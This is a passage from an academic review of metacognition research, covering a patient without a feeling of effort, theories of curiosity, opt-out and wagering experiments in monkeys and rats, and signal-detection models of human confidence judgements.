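*Effortless control* (Naccache, Dehaene and colleagues, 2005) describes a patient who adapted to difficulty even though she had lost the feeling of mental effort. If that feeling guides mental work, people who lose it should struggle to adapt. The patient, a 50-year-old woman called RMB, had damage to her left frontal lobe, including the left anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers associate both the left and right anterior cingulate cortex with cognitive control.

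RMB did a version of the Stroop task, in which people report the ink colour of a word that may name a different colour. She took 707 milliseconds on average when word and ink matched, and 827 when they conflicted. Relative to her overall speed, this delay was within the normal range. She also adjusted from one trial to the next. Conflict slowed her by 176 milliseconds after a matching trial, but by only 53 after a conflicting one. When at least 70 per cent of the trials in a block involved conflict, Naccache and colleagues could no longer detect the slowing.

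RMB told them, however, that she felt no difference in difficulty. To test this, they presented 96 pairs of trials and asked after each pair which trial had felt harder. Ten healthy people chose the slower trial in 67 to 85 per cent of pairs. RMB chose it in 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, and did no better when she answered by pressing a button marked with a happy or sad face. Poor memory does not explain this, because she could say whether a trial had involved conflict 82 per cent of the time and which of two responses had taken longer 75 per cent of the time. She could have scored well on the effort question by naming the slower trial, so she appears to have been trying to answer from feeling.

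In the healthy group, the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with emotional arousal, rose more after conflicting trials. RMB's stayed flat throughout the task, although it rose normally when she looked at emotional pictures. Naccache and colleagues suggest that the feeling of effort is a by-product of control and plays no part in causing it.

The case supports this suggestion well for adjustments from one trial to the next, though it is only one patient. It is weaker evidence against an unconscious signal of effort, because electrical activity that probably came from RMB's undamaged right anterior cingulate still varied with conflict. A signal may therefore have guided her attention without reaching the regions that produce the feeling, roughly as Naccache and colleagues propose. The experiments also measured how she adjusted within a task she had already agreed to do, whereas Carruthers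 and Williams make a claim about decisions to exert effort. Offering her an easy task and a hard one for the same pay would have tested that claim more directly. She also had trouble with problem solving and with doing two tasks at once, so felt effort might matter more in complicated work than in naming colours.

RMB's case also shows that some self-knowledge can survive without the signal. After one conflicting trial, she said it "should be more difficult to me" but that she felt no sensation of difficulty. She knew which trials ought to be hard and roughly how long she had taken on them, which amounts to a small self-model.

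Such knowledge may not be enough to guide choices. In a gambling task, RMB drew as many cards from the losing decks as from the winning ones, although she could say which decks were bad. Her skin showed no anticipatory response before she drew from a bad deck. The missing signal concerned money rather than effort, but the result fits the idea that a loss or an effort affects a decision only when something makes it feel bad.

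### Curiosity and the content "unknown"

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* cites experiments in which monkeys and pigeons gave something up to learn early whether a reward was coming, even though they could not affect the outcome. This behaviour looks like curiosity, which philosophers have traditionally analysed as a desire to know something. If that analysis is right, a curious animal must be able to represent knowledge, and it seems doubtful that pigeons can.

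In 2018, Carruthers proposed that curiosity is a desire-like attitude towards a question. A lost bee's curiosity, for example, is directed at the question of where the hive is, and it drives the bee to search. This question is about the world, so the bee does not need to represent its own mind.

The difficulty is explaining what triggers curiosity. Fear begins when a creature appraises something as dangerous, and the equivalent for curiosity would seem to be appraising something as unknown to oneself. Carruthers first replied that ignorance can cause curiosity even if nothing represents it. According to a common theory of recognition, evidence for each interpretation of a stimulus builds up in a separate population of neurons. These populations inhibit one another, and the first to reach a threshold determines the interpretation. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male threaten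 the alpha male. The populations for "the alpha will win" and "the beta will win" may hold each other below the threshold. On Carruthers's first account, this stalemate makes her look up and watch without any signal of her ignorance.

Carruthers later added a separate population that represents ignorance and competes with the others. One reason was that curiosity often starts almost immediately, whereas a system that waited for every interpretation to fail would need a time limit. He also drew on experiments in which people decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. Researchers have modelled these decisions successfully with a population that grows more active as recognition fails.

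In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) recounts an example in which a cat meets a mechanical toy for the first time. The toy partly activates the cat's representations of a mouse and a ball, which prompt different actions, such as pouncing or patting. Because neither representation fits well, the population for "not known" gains strength, and the cat approaches cautiously to investigate. The cat needs representations of mice and balls for this signal to compete with, but they represent the world rather than the cat's own states.

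Carruthers explains the signal's content much as Shea explains the content of prediction errors. The signal carries the information that the toy is unknown, and it persists because that information leads to useful behaviour. Carruthers adds that the signal represents the cat's ignorance directly, without representing it as ignorance, so it contributes nothing to self-awareness.

The word experiments, however, suggest a deflationary reading. The extra population in those models stands for "not a word", which describes the letters, not the reader. Similarly, the cat's signal might mean only "neither a mouse nor a ball". The two readings differ when the cat fails to recognise its own ball in poor light. The signal is then false on the deflationary reading, because the object is a ball, but true on Carruthers's, because the cat has not recognised it. Since the cat needs a closer look in this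 case, Carruthers's reading better explains why the signal is useful.

### A question or an urge to explore?

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* keeps the signal of ignorance but leaves out the question. When the signal wins, it automatically activates investigative movements such as looking, sniffing and approaching. The brain predicts and appraises the results of these movements, which come to seem attractive. Learning is then rewarding, and as the creature learns, the signal and the urge weaken.

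This account has two main advantages. First, it explains why curiosity fades gradually. A young rat in a new maze becomes a little more familiar with it on every run, whereas a question such as "What is near here?" is answered as soon as the rat finds anything. The rat's question could be a more detailed one, about all the landmarks it needs to find its way around, but a rat seems unlikely to represent anything so elaborate. Second, the account makes it easier to see how curiosity competes with other motives. Someone who is curious about a bear and also afraid of it has to weigh the two motives. It is easy to see how watching the bear could seem attractive or unattractive, but much less clear how a question could.

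The accounts differ in what a creature needs to use the signal. If curiosity involves questions, the creature must be able to represent something like "what", "where" and "who". On the motor account, it needs a set of movements and a way of valuing their results. Neither account requires a self-model. But a signal that varies only with how unknown something is doesn't identify what is unknown, and a strange noise calls for different behaviour from an unfamiliar place. As with prediction errors, something has to link each signal to its object.

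### Failed searches of memory

Carruthers and Williams attribute the same content, "unknown", to the signals in a failed memory search. In the search for the capital of Finland, a population for "unknown" could compete with half-remembered names and end the search when it won. It would need candidate names to compete with, but no beliefs about how memory works, so producing this signal could be as simple as producing f.

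The signal is also more plausibly about the person here. If someone can't produce an answer they knew yesterday, the question is no harder than it was, but their access to the answer has changed, and the signal changes with it.

But the "unknown" signal, like f, is too coarse to explain what people do next. It would be strong whether they had never learned the capital or had it on the tip of their tongue. People also seem to rely on a feeling of knowing, so human memory search probably uses at least one other signal, even if it uses no model of why searches fail.

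### Nagel's appetite for surprise

Nagel agrees with Carruthers that curiosity is widespread among animals, but she doubts that a reaction to the unknown can explain it. One of her objections is that a false belief can switch the signal off. If the cat wrongly decides that the toy is a mouse, its hesitation ends just as it would if the cat had discovered the truth. Carruthers sometimes describes the aim of curiosity as knowledge and sometimes as belief. Nagel argues that if any belief will do, the usefulness of curiosity is harder to explain, since a creature gains little from settling on a false belief.

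She also thinks the account makes curiosity too passive. Rats will cross an electrified floor to explore new territory, and hungry rats whose bedding has been replaced will explore it before eating food in plain view. The bedding example is less of a problem for Carruthers than it seems, since fresh bedding could itself trigger the signal. Nagel's example of a sealed envelope is harder for him to explain. The envelope looks the same after three days on the hall table, yet curiosity about its contents keeps growing.

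Carruthers also requires that the creature's ignorance be relevant to its goals or interests. Nagel doubts this, and cites an experiment by Hsee and Ruan in which people waiting for another study could pass the time by clicking trick pens. Pens with red stickers gave a mildly painful shock, pens with green stickers did not, and pens with yellow stickers might do either. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. They probably had no long-standing interest in pens. Their preference for yellow does fit the competition that Carruthers describes, because "shock" and "no shock" would inhibit each other. The result therefore counts more against his relevance requirement than against the signal.

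Nagel proposes that curiosity is an appetite for surprise rather than a reaction to ignorance. A curious creature finds it rewarding when events violate its expectations, so actions that have led to surprise become attractive. Because creatures learn from violated expectations, pursuing surprise usually brings knowledge, even if the creature can't represent knowledge. Nagel compares this to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain respond to ion concentration, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. Similarly, the brain detects surprise, but the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge. Surprise can also occur without a gain in knowledge, as when an illusion surprises a creature and leaves it with a false belief.

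Nagel's account explains active exploration better than Carruthers's does. It also fits evidence that people report the most curiosity about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and less when they are sure of it or have no idea. If curiosity simply increased with ignorance, people would be most curious when they had no idea of the answer. Carruthers could explain part of this pattern, because his signal of ignorance becomes active only when other interpretations are also active, and a completely baffling stimulus may activate none.

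Surprise, however, is a less distinctive candidate for model-free metacognition than a signal of ignorance. It is a kind of prediction error, and producing it takes only an expectation and an outcome. Whether it is about the creature's expectation or just about the event depends on the same arguments as before. If Nagel is right, an animal could also be curious without representing anything as unknown when it starts to explore. It would need only a stored value for exploring, raised by earlier surprises.

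Surprise alone can also mislead a creature. Nagel describes reinforcement learning work in which Pathak and colleagues rewarded artificial agents for reaching outcomes they had failed to predict. The agents explored large mazes well and ignored random visual noise. But agents of this kind can still get stuck if they can produce chance events themselves, for instance by flipping coins or changing channels on a television that picks channels at random. Each result is a little surprising, so the agents keep being rewarded even though there is nothing more to learn.

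Haber and colleagues gave their artificial agents a world model and a self-model. The self-model tracked the situations in which the world model tended to fail, and the agents used it to plan longer sequences of actions that would take them into such situations. Nagel suggests that self-consciousness may similarly help people avoid wasting their curiosity on trivial chance events, although she concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels. Animals may avoid this problem more simply, because they rarely have a way to produce chance events at will. A surprise signal alone may therefore work well for an animal in the wild but fail when chance events are easy to produce, as they are with a television.

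## Do animals that decline hard trials monitor themselves?

Most experiments on self-monitoring in animals concern uncertainty rather than effort or curiosity. A monkey that skips a trial it would probably have got wrong behaves as if it knew that it didn't know the answer. Whether it monitors itself depends on what makes it skip, and researchers have designed several tests to identify the cause.

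### Declining, betting and looking first

*Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) describes the standard opt-out test for macaques. On each trial, the monkey judges, for example, whether a pattern of pixels is dense or sparse. A correct answer earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a "time out", a dull wait before the next trial. The monkey can also touch a third symbol to skip straight to the next trial. Most macaques touch this symbol more often as the judgement gets harder. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes a variant by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a smaller but certain reward instead.

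Researchers have used the same design to study memory. A monkey sees a picture, waits, and can then take or decline a test on it. Monkeys decline more often after longer waits, when they are more likely to have forgotten the picture.

A weakness of the opt-out test is that each trial produces either an answer or a refusal, never both. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, point out that an animal might opt out because its attention or motivation has dropped. Wagering tests avoid this problem because the animal answers and then bets on its answer. In one version by Beran and colleagues, chimpanzees answered a memory question on a computer, and a correct answer sent food to a distant dispenser. A sound later signaled the food, but a chimpanzee that waited for it had to work much harder to collect the food. The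 chimpanzees tended to head for the dispenser before the sound when they had answered correctly and to stay put when they had not.

Information-seeking tests give the animal a chance to look before it chooses. An experimenter hides food in one of two places, sometimes in the animal's view and sometimes out of it. Macaques and apes tend to look first when they haven't seen where the food went, whereas capuchin monkeys don't. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports a test of one 13-year-old arctic fox, whose choices gave no sign of metacognition, and describes the results from dogs as mixed. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins fail because they like to try everything quickly. A failure may therefore reflect how an animal solves problems rather than what it can monitor.

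### Transfer to new stimuli

An animal could pass an opt-out test by memorising which stimuli to avoid. Langland-Hassan illustrates this in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* with a task in which monkeys had to touch the longest of nine lines. A monkey could learn a rule about the lines alone, touching the longest when it is much longer than the rest and the opt-out key when the two longest are nearly equal. To rule this out, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) added a second phase with new kinds of stimuli that the monkeys had never associated with opting out, and the monkeys immediately used the key adaptively.

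Experimenters can also undermine the test by rewarding the opt-out response directly. The monkey may then learn to press the third key for stimuli in the middle of the range, as it might learn to respond to any other category. In *The comparative study of metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to confirm that this practice supports associative explanations.

In 2009, the psychologist Robert Hampton proposed rules for a valid test of self-monitoring, and Proust (2019) adopts them in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*. The animal must perform a task that experimenters can score, and its accuracy must vary. A second behaviour, such as declining a trial, must regulate how the animal performs the task and improve its results. This second behaviour must not depend on competition between visible stimuli, on cues in the environment, or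 on the animal noticing its own behaviour, such as how long it hesitated.

Successful transfer is evidence that the animal isn't relying on a memorised list of stimuli, but not that it has a self-model. The number f in the memory search would transfer just as well, because it rises with failed retrievals whatever the question is about. A self-model is for combining information about one's own processing in new ways, and none of these tests requires the animal to do that.

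### Confidence or risk?

Three explanations remain for why a monkey opts out of a hard trial. It may have a self-model that includes its own uncertainty. It may have no self-model, only a signal of how well its own processing is going. Or, as Carruthers and Williams believe, it may represent nothing about itself and just estimate how likely each action is to be rewarded.

One argument that macaques are aware of their uncertainty is that people behave much as they do on the same tests, and say they opted out because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams consider this weak evidence. People habitually explain behaviour in terms of mental states, so they would give this explanation afterwards even if they hadn't been aware of their uncertainty at the time. And if they had been aware of it, the uncertainty itself, rather than their awareness of it, might have caused the choice. Psychologists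 have known since Nisbett and Wilson's work in 1977 that people are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings caused them to act.

On the risk account, the monkey's feeling about a response it imagines depends on the payoff it expects. If R is the value of the reward, T is the cost of a time out and p is the probability of a correct answer, answering is worth

pR − (1 − p)T

and the monkey should opt out when this is less than the value of opting out. Suppose that a reward is worth 1 and opting out is worth 0.25, and that a time out costs a macaque 0.6 but doesn't bother a capuchin at all. When both have to guess between two answers, answering is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the macaque, which should opt out, and 0.5 to the capuchin, which should guess. With six possible answers, a guess is worth only about 0.17 even to the capuchin, so it should opt out too.

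Real capuchins behave this way. In a 2009 study, they did not use the opt-out symbol adaptively, and some researchers concluded that they lacked a capacity that macaques have. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk. In 2016, Beran and colleagues gave capuchins a choice among six items instead of two, which cut a guesser's chance of success from 50 per cent to below 20. The capuchins began to opt out adaptively. The result supports the idea that risk affects whether an animal opts out, but it doesn't show how the animal estimates p, its probability of answering correctly. That probability depends both on the pixels on the screen and on how well the animal can tell the stimuli apart.

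J. David Smith, Justin Couchman and Michael Beran have long defended a metacognitive interpretation. In *A Tale of Two Comparative Psychologies* (2014), they connect the research to the evolution of reflective minds and self-awareness. They argue that the processes behind uncertainty responses sit above perception and memory in a hierarchy of control. Smith and his colleagues also found that a second task that demands attention disrupts a monkey's uncertainty responses, which would be surprising if those responses were simple habits.

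Carruthers accepts their case against simple habits, so the dispute is over what the monkeys are thinking about. He replies that imagining an action also takes working memory, so his account predicts the same disruption, and the experiment on attention doesn't favour either side. On the hierarchy, he argues that attention controls perception, but no one considers attention a form of metacognition. This reply is convincing, because regulating a process is different from representing it.

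Carruthers and Williams add an evolutionary argument. If monkeys could monitor their own minds, they would expect people to be very good at it, since human life depends heavily on learning and on reasoning with others. But human metacognition is only weakly accurate and develops late. Exact arithmetic also develops late, even though animals have a sense of approximate number, but Carruthers and Williams point out that arithmetic is a recent cultural invention that evolution has had little time to improve. Their argument counts more against an inherited self-model than against a self-signal, because a signal could guide decisions to skip or persist quite well even if people were bad at putting their confidence into words.

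Proust's reply to the risk account relies on experiments that separate uncertainty from other influences on choice. In one by Zakrzewski and colleagues, monkeys earned tokens for classifying patterns as sparse or dense, and a single error lost them all their saved tokens. Before classifying a pattern, they could "cash out" their savings, but doing so brought a time out. They still faced the trial after cashing out, so a monkey that merely disliked difficult patterns gained nothing by doing so. The monkeys cashed out in large numbers when they were uncertain.

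This result rules out simple avoidance of difficult stimuli, but it fits the risk account well. A monkey with five tokens and a 0.6 chance of answering correctly can expect to lose 0.4 × 5 = 2 tokens if it doesn't cash out, and it needs only an estimate of that loss to act sensibly.

### "This is hard"

Langland-Hassan presents a challenge from the psychologist Josef Perner that applies to all of these tests. A monkey might opt out because it judges that the trial is difficult. That judgement would transfer to new stimuli, but it could be about the trial rather than the monkey, even though it depends on the monkey's abilities. Similarly, the judgement "this room is hot" depends on the speaker's body but is about the room.

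According to Langland-Hassan, Proust doesn't answer this challenge, because she requires that an animal's responses not depend on cues in the environment but doesn't explain why difficulty isn't such a cue. Her theory also permits both readings. She proposes that the brain has two accumulators. One gathers evidence for each answer, and the other uses past successes and failures to adjust how much evidence the animal needs before it acts. The second can naturally be described as adjusting a level of confidence, though Langland-Hassan notes that one could equally describe it as adjusting the level of difficulty at which answering is worthwhile.

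One solution is to say that the second process represents the content of the first, as Shea says of prediction errors. Langland-Hassan worries that this would make metacognition too common. The brain constantly predicts and corrects the body's movements, so swatting a fly would count as metacognition. Proust avoids the problem by denying that feelings of confidence are metarepresentations. She holds that they reflect features of the processing, such as its speed, rather than its content. She adds that metacognition involves conscious feelings that an agent can use or ignore in pursuit of information, whereas the corrections that guide a swat are automatic and usually serve no such goal. Her account excludes swatting, but it makes whether animals monitor themselves depend on whether they have conscious feelings of confidence, which is harder to establish than whether they opt out.

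Langland-Hassan prefers to accept that the monkey's judgement is about the task. A creature that also had the concept of uncertainty could learn the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". The monkey's ability to judge difficulty would then be one component of self-knowledge, even though the monkey represents only how difficult the task is.

However, "difficult" can mean difficult for most animals or difficult for this animal at this moment. An experimenter can separate the two by presenting the same stimulus many times. If the animal is more confident when it answers correctly than when it answers incorrectly, its confidence cannot depend on the stimulus alone.

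### Rats that bet with their time

Lak and colleagues trained ten rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go to a left or right port, depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. After a correct choice, water arrived at the port between 0.5 and 8 seconds later. Nothing marked a wrong choice, so the rat waited until it gave up and started a new trial. To measure how long the rats would wait after correct choices too, the researchers withheld the water on 10 to 15 per cent of those trials.

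A rat should leave once the chance of water in the next moment is worth less than starting again. Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time W from this principle:

W = τ ln[(C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − kτ) / kτ)]

C is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, τ is a constant of 1.5 seconds describing the distribution of delays, and k is the rate of reward the rat can expect from starting again. If kτ is 0.1, the second fraction is 9, and the formula becomes W = 1.5 ln[9C / (1 − C)]. The rat should then wait longer when it is more confident, and leave at once if C is only 0.1.

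They assumed that confidence depends on how far the perceived mixture is from the 50:50 boundary. Perception is noisy, so the same mixture smells different from one trial to the next. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A 56:44 mixture might smell like 60:40 on one trial, so the animal chooses correctly with a confidence of 0.84 and waits 5.8 seconds. On another trial it might smell like 49:51, so the animal chooses incorrectly with a confidence of 0.54 and waits 3.5 seconds.

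The model also predicts that difficulty has opposite effects on waiting time after correct and incorrect choices. With an easier mixture, the perceived odour usually falls far on the correct side of the boundary, so the rats should wait longer after correct choices. An error happens only when noise pushes the perceived odour across the boundary, and then it usually lands just beyond it, so the rats should wait less after errors. The rats showed this pattern. Their accuracy also rose with waiting time, from chance on the trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on those with the longest.

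The rats were therefore responding to more than the difficulty of the mixture. A defender of Perner could say that the signal is still about the odour and means something like "nearly balanced". But a rat might smell an 80:20 mixture, perceive it as 49:51 and choose the wrong port. "Nearly balanced" is false of that odour, yet the rat is right to leave early. If the signal means "this choice may well be wrong", it is accurate, and its accuracy explains why leaving is sensible. The same kind of argument favoured Shea's reading of prediction errors.

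It does not rule out the risk account, though, because "water is unlikely to come here" is just as accurate and explains the rat's departure just as well. The derivation of the formula shows why the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Lak and colleagues begin with the probability that the trial will bring a reward, then replace it with the rat's confidence. They can do this because correct choices are always rewarded, apart from the few trials with no water.

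### Silencing the signal

The same team asked whether the brain produces this signal separately from the choice. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps predict the outcomes of actions. In the four rats they analysed, the drug did not change how accurately the rats chose or how long they waited on average. But the rats waited less after correct choices and more after errors than they did without it, so waiting time predicted less reliably whether a choice was correct.

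A general loss of motivation would have shortened all the waits, so it can't explain this result. In three rats whose injections missed the target to one side, the drug affected neither choices nor waits. In two others, the injections also reached a region that processes smell, and the rats chose less accurately. These numbers are small, but the main effect appeared in all four rats with well-placed injections.

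The experiment shows that a rat can lose the ability to use its confidence and still be able to choose. Lak and colleagues think the orbitofrontal cortex more likely receives confidence from elsewhere than computes it, but they leave the question open. They also note that the region matters most when an animal has to infer a value instead of looking up a stored one. That inference may rely on a model of the task, but the task model need not include a model of the rat.

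In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto and his team report a similar result for memory in two macaques. A monkey saw a list of four pictures and then a test screen. It had to choose the picture from the list if the screen showed one, and a "not seen" symbol otherwise. It then placed a high or a low bet on its answer. Over 32 sessions, the monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones. They were slower when they answered wrongly, but they answered equally fast before high and low bets, so they did not seem to be using their hesitation as a cue.

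The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains to find areas that were more active before high bets, and silenced two of them with muscimol in nine sessions each. When they silenced part of area 9, in the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys' bets matched their accuracy less well for the first three pictures, but not significantly less well for the last. Silencing part of area 6 impaired bets on the last picture, but not significantly those on the first three. Neither injection impaired recognition, and injections of salt water had no effect. Juntendo University (2018) describes a later experiment by the same group, in which silencing area 10 impaired the monkeys' confidence judgments about pictures they had not seen, but not about those they had.

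This makes it unlikely that monkeys bet on their memories using one central signal whose loss would impair every bet. Other evidence suggests a more general signal. Masset, Ott and colleagues argue in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that a confidence signal can support metacognition only if it arises whatever the source of information and guides several kinds of behaviour. They describe the orbitofrontal signal as meeting both conditions. The two findings are compatible if specialised signals feed into a general one, and Lak and colleagues suggest roughly this role for the orbitofrontal cortex.

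Miyamoto and colleagues also considered whether the activity before high bets reflected an expected reward. They think this is unlikely, because areas that respond to reward were not more active while the monkeys were remembering. The areas linked to confidence about old pictures also barely overlapped with those for new pictures, although both kinds of picture offered the same rewards. This is good evidence against a general reward signal. But an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be rewarded would have to draw on memory, and could well differ between old and new pictures.

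### Two kinds of probability

To separate confidence from risk as explanations, an experiment has to vary the chance of being right independently of the chance that a right answer will be rewarded. Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues call these internal and external probability in *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, a study of human participants. Many brain areas responded similarly to both, but one area near the front of the prefrontal cortex was especially important for internal probability. When the researchers disrupted it, people took on perceptual decisions that they were likely to fail.

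A similar experiment with rats could use a tone to signal that a correct choice on the current trial has only a 50 per cent chance of earning water. The rats should then wait less. The tone should weaken their orbitofrontal signal if that signal represents the chance of water, but leave it unchanged if it represents the chance that they chose correctly. In the second case, some other process should combine the signal with the tone. Proust reports that in an earlier rat study by Kepecs and colleagues, about 20 per cent of orbitofrontal neurons predicted the outcome of a decision, and their activity followed accuracy, not predicted reward. This favours a self-signal, but accuracy and expected reward are hard to separate when every correct choice is rewarded equally.

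### Do opting out and confidence judgements share resources?

People can take the same opt-out tests as animals and can also report how sure they are. If opting out involves metacognition, it might draw on the same resources as these reports. Carruthers predicted that it would not. He argued that people who have difficulty representing mental states, as many autistic people do, should still opt out adaptively but judge their own uncertainty less accurately.

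Nicholson, Williams and colleagues tested this prediction in 2019, and Carruthers and Williams summarise their results. Autistic adults and a matched comparison group did an opt-out task modelled closely on the animal ones, and also reported their confidence about similar material. The two groups did equally well on the opt-out task, but the autistic group did worse on the confidence judgements. Across participants, skill at mindreading (attributing mental states to others) accounted for a significant part of the differences in confidence judgements but was unrelated to opting out. Within each group, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

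The pattern is striking because Carruthers had predicted the dissociation. But two tasks can rely on the same ability even if the correlation between them is near zero. Drivers need good sight both to park and to read road signs, but among people who all see well, skill at one need not predict skill at the other. An opt-out task that measured individual differences poorly could also miss a real difference between the groups.

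Studies of children provide some independent support. Proust cites work by Bernard and colleagues in which three-year-olds skipped hard visual trials adaptively, and their success was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs. In a study by Paulus and colleagues, children aged about three and a half rated their confidence on a scale of five smiling faces. Their ratings did not differ between pairs they remembered and pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. By contrast, Lyons and Ghetti found that children's opting out and verbal confidence followed similar patterns, but they had first taught the children which words to use for their feelings of uncertainty.

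Carruthers and Williams also proposed a test of information seeking in which people do two tasks at once. One group would seek information while judging their confidence, and another while doing a task that involved no metacognition. The two added tasks would have to be equally hard, because almost any demanding task can disrupt another by taking up attention. If information seeking used metacognitive resources, judging confidence should disrupt it more than the other task did, but Carruthers and Williams predicted no difference. In their 2022 paper, they concluded from recent studies that human metacognitive judgements share no resources with the behavioural tests used on animals.

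These findings are evidence against a self-model in animals that opt out, since people appear to do the same task without the abilities they use to judge their own minds. They are weaker evidence against a self-signal. In 2019, Carruthers and Williams conceded that people might have two wholly separate kinds of metacognition, only one of which depended on mindreading, but they saw little reason to believe it. Proust believes there are two kinds and expects this sort of separation between them. But she also holds that adults use their concepts of mental states to interpret their feelings of confidence. If the signal behind opting out produced those feelings, people who opted out well should also have tended to judge their confidence well, but in Nicholson and colleagues' study they did not.

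## How do people arrive at a confidence judgement?

Unlike rats and monkeys, people can put a number on their confidence. Someone who judges that a faint pattern tilts to the left can add that they are 70 per cent sure. Nicholson and colleagues' results suggest that such reports draw on more than the signal that drives opting out. People may either base their confidence directly on the evidence that drove the choice or infer it using a model of how well their decisions tend to go.

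### Reading confidence off the evidence

Signal detection theory treats a perceptual decision as a comparison between a noisy internal quantity and a cut-off. Suppose some dots drift either right (+1) or left (−1), with equal odds. The observer has only a sample x, which equals the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ = 1. The observer answers "+1" if x is above 0 and "−1" otherwise, and is right about 84 per cent of the time.

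If x is 0.5, the observer answers "+1". A sample of 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely when the truth is +1 as when it is −1, so the answer has a probability of 2.7 / 3.7 = 0.73 of being correct. In general,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|/σ²))

The probability that the answer is correct depends only on the distance of x from the cut-off. It is 0.5 at the cut-off and rises as x moves away in either direction. An optimal read-out of this kind never falls below 0.5, because the observer always gives the answer that the sample favours. The observer may therefore be unsure, but can never conclude that the answer they have just given is probably wrong.

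Direct read-out is the closest thing in human confidence research to a lone self-signal. The distance |x| rises and falls with the chance of being right, so observers can use it to rank their answers without knowing anything about their own perception. To state a probability, they also need a value for σ. A sample of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.56 if σ is 2, and 0.98 if σ is 0.5. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) calls a report of the signal's size heuristic, and contrasts it with an optimal report of how likely the decision is to be correct.

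*Reverse engineering of metacognition* (Guggenmos and Wyart, 2022) models optimal observers, who convert evidence into a probability using an estimate of their own sensory noise. An observer who underestimates the noise will be overconfident. The paper also describes conversion rules that don't use this estimate. For instance, an observer could learn from feedback how often answers with a given signal strength are right. A signal alone can therefore rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence doesn't match how often the answers are right.

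It is also unclear whether the 0.73 is about the dots or the observer. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2024) separates certainty about the world from confidence in one's own decision. He counts the second as model-free metacognition in Carruthers and Williams's sense, because its accuracy depends on the person's own mental state. If the observer's finger slips and presses "−1", certainty that the dots drift right should stay at 0.73, but confidence in the response should drop to 0.27. A pure read-out of |x| would still give 0.73, because it is calculated as if the response had followed the sample.

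### Inferring one's own accuracy

People notice their slips. When they press the wrong key under time pressure, an electrical response in the brain peaks about a tenth of a second later, before any feedback. Noticing a slip and changing one's mind both seem to require a confidence below 0.5 in the original choice, which direct read-out can't produce.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, explain error detection by proposing that a person has two noisy samples of the evidence. They first describe two people watching the same moving dots. One chooses a direction, and the other, who sees the choice but not the sample behind it, uses her own sample to judge whether the choice was right. In their second-order model, one person does both. She uses one sample to choose and the other to judge her confidence, treating the choice itself as further evidence. The samples might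 differ because they travel along separate pathways, because one arrives later, or because one is a degraded copy of the other.

Suppose again that the first sample is 0.5 and the observer answers "+1". The second sample is −1, its noise is also 1, and it is independent of the first given the truth. Confidence depends on how likely the second sample and the choice are together under each possible truth.

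If the truth is +1: 0.135 × 0.841 = 0.114

If the truth is −1: 1 × 0.159 = 0.159

The first number in each line is the relative likelihood of a sample of −1, and the second is the probability that this observer would answer "+1". The chance that the answer is right is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.159), or about 0.42. Since this is below 0.5, the observer has detected a likely error. The second sample alone would have put the chance at 0.12. The observer's answer of "+1" raises it because the observer is usually right, which makes the answer itself evidence for +1.

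The figures 0.841 and 0.159 describe the observer rather than the dots, and they depend on how noisy the observer believes their own choices to be. Given the same choice and the same second sample, an observer who believes this noise is 2 will have a confidence of 0.23, while one who believes it is 0.5 will have a confidence of 0.85 and notice nothing wrong. The full inference uses estimates of the noise in each sample and of the correlation between them. These estimates form a minimal self-model because the observer can update each one separately and combine them to judge confidence in a new case. They include no account of why errors happen and no concept of belief.

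In this example, confidence in "+1" falls below 0.5 whenever the second sample is below −0.83. A system that had learned this threshold from feedback could flag the same likely errors more simply, without representing its noise. But the threshold would be wrong if conditions changed. If the noise in the choices doubled, the correct threshold would be about −0.40, and a system with an estimate of its noise could work this out as soon as it updated the estimate.

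A system can also detect errors without using its choice as evidence. In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, the system adds evidence that arrives after the choice to the original sample. If the first sample is 0.5 and the new one is −1, the total is −0.5, and the chance that "+1" was right is 0.27. This is lower than the second-order observer's 0.42 because the system still has the exact value of the first sample, whereas the second-order observer has only its sign. A single running signal can therefore reveal an error if it continues after the choice and something compares it with the choice. Fleming and Daw doubt that later evidence can explain the fastest error detection. Its speed suggests that evidence against the choice was already building up in parallel.

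### Evidence for a second source

As the stimulus gets stronger, people's confidence rises when they are right and falls when they are wrong, as the waiting times of Lak and colleagues' rats did. Fleming and Daw show in simulations that direct read-out, the postdecisional model and the second-order model all produce this pattern, so it doesn't help distinguish between them, even though it looks like self-evaluation.

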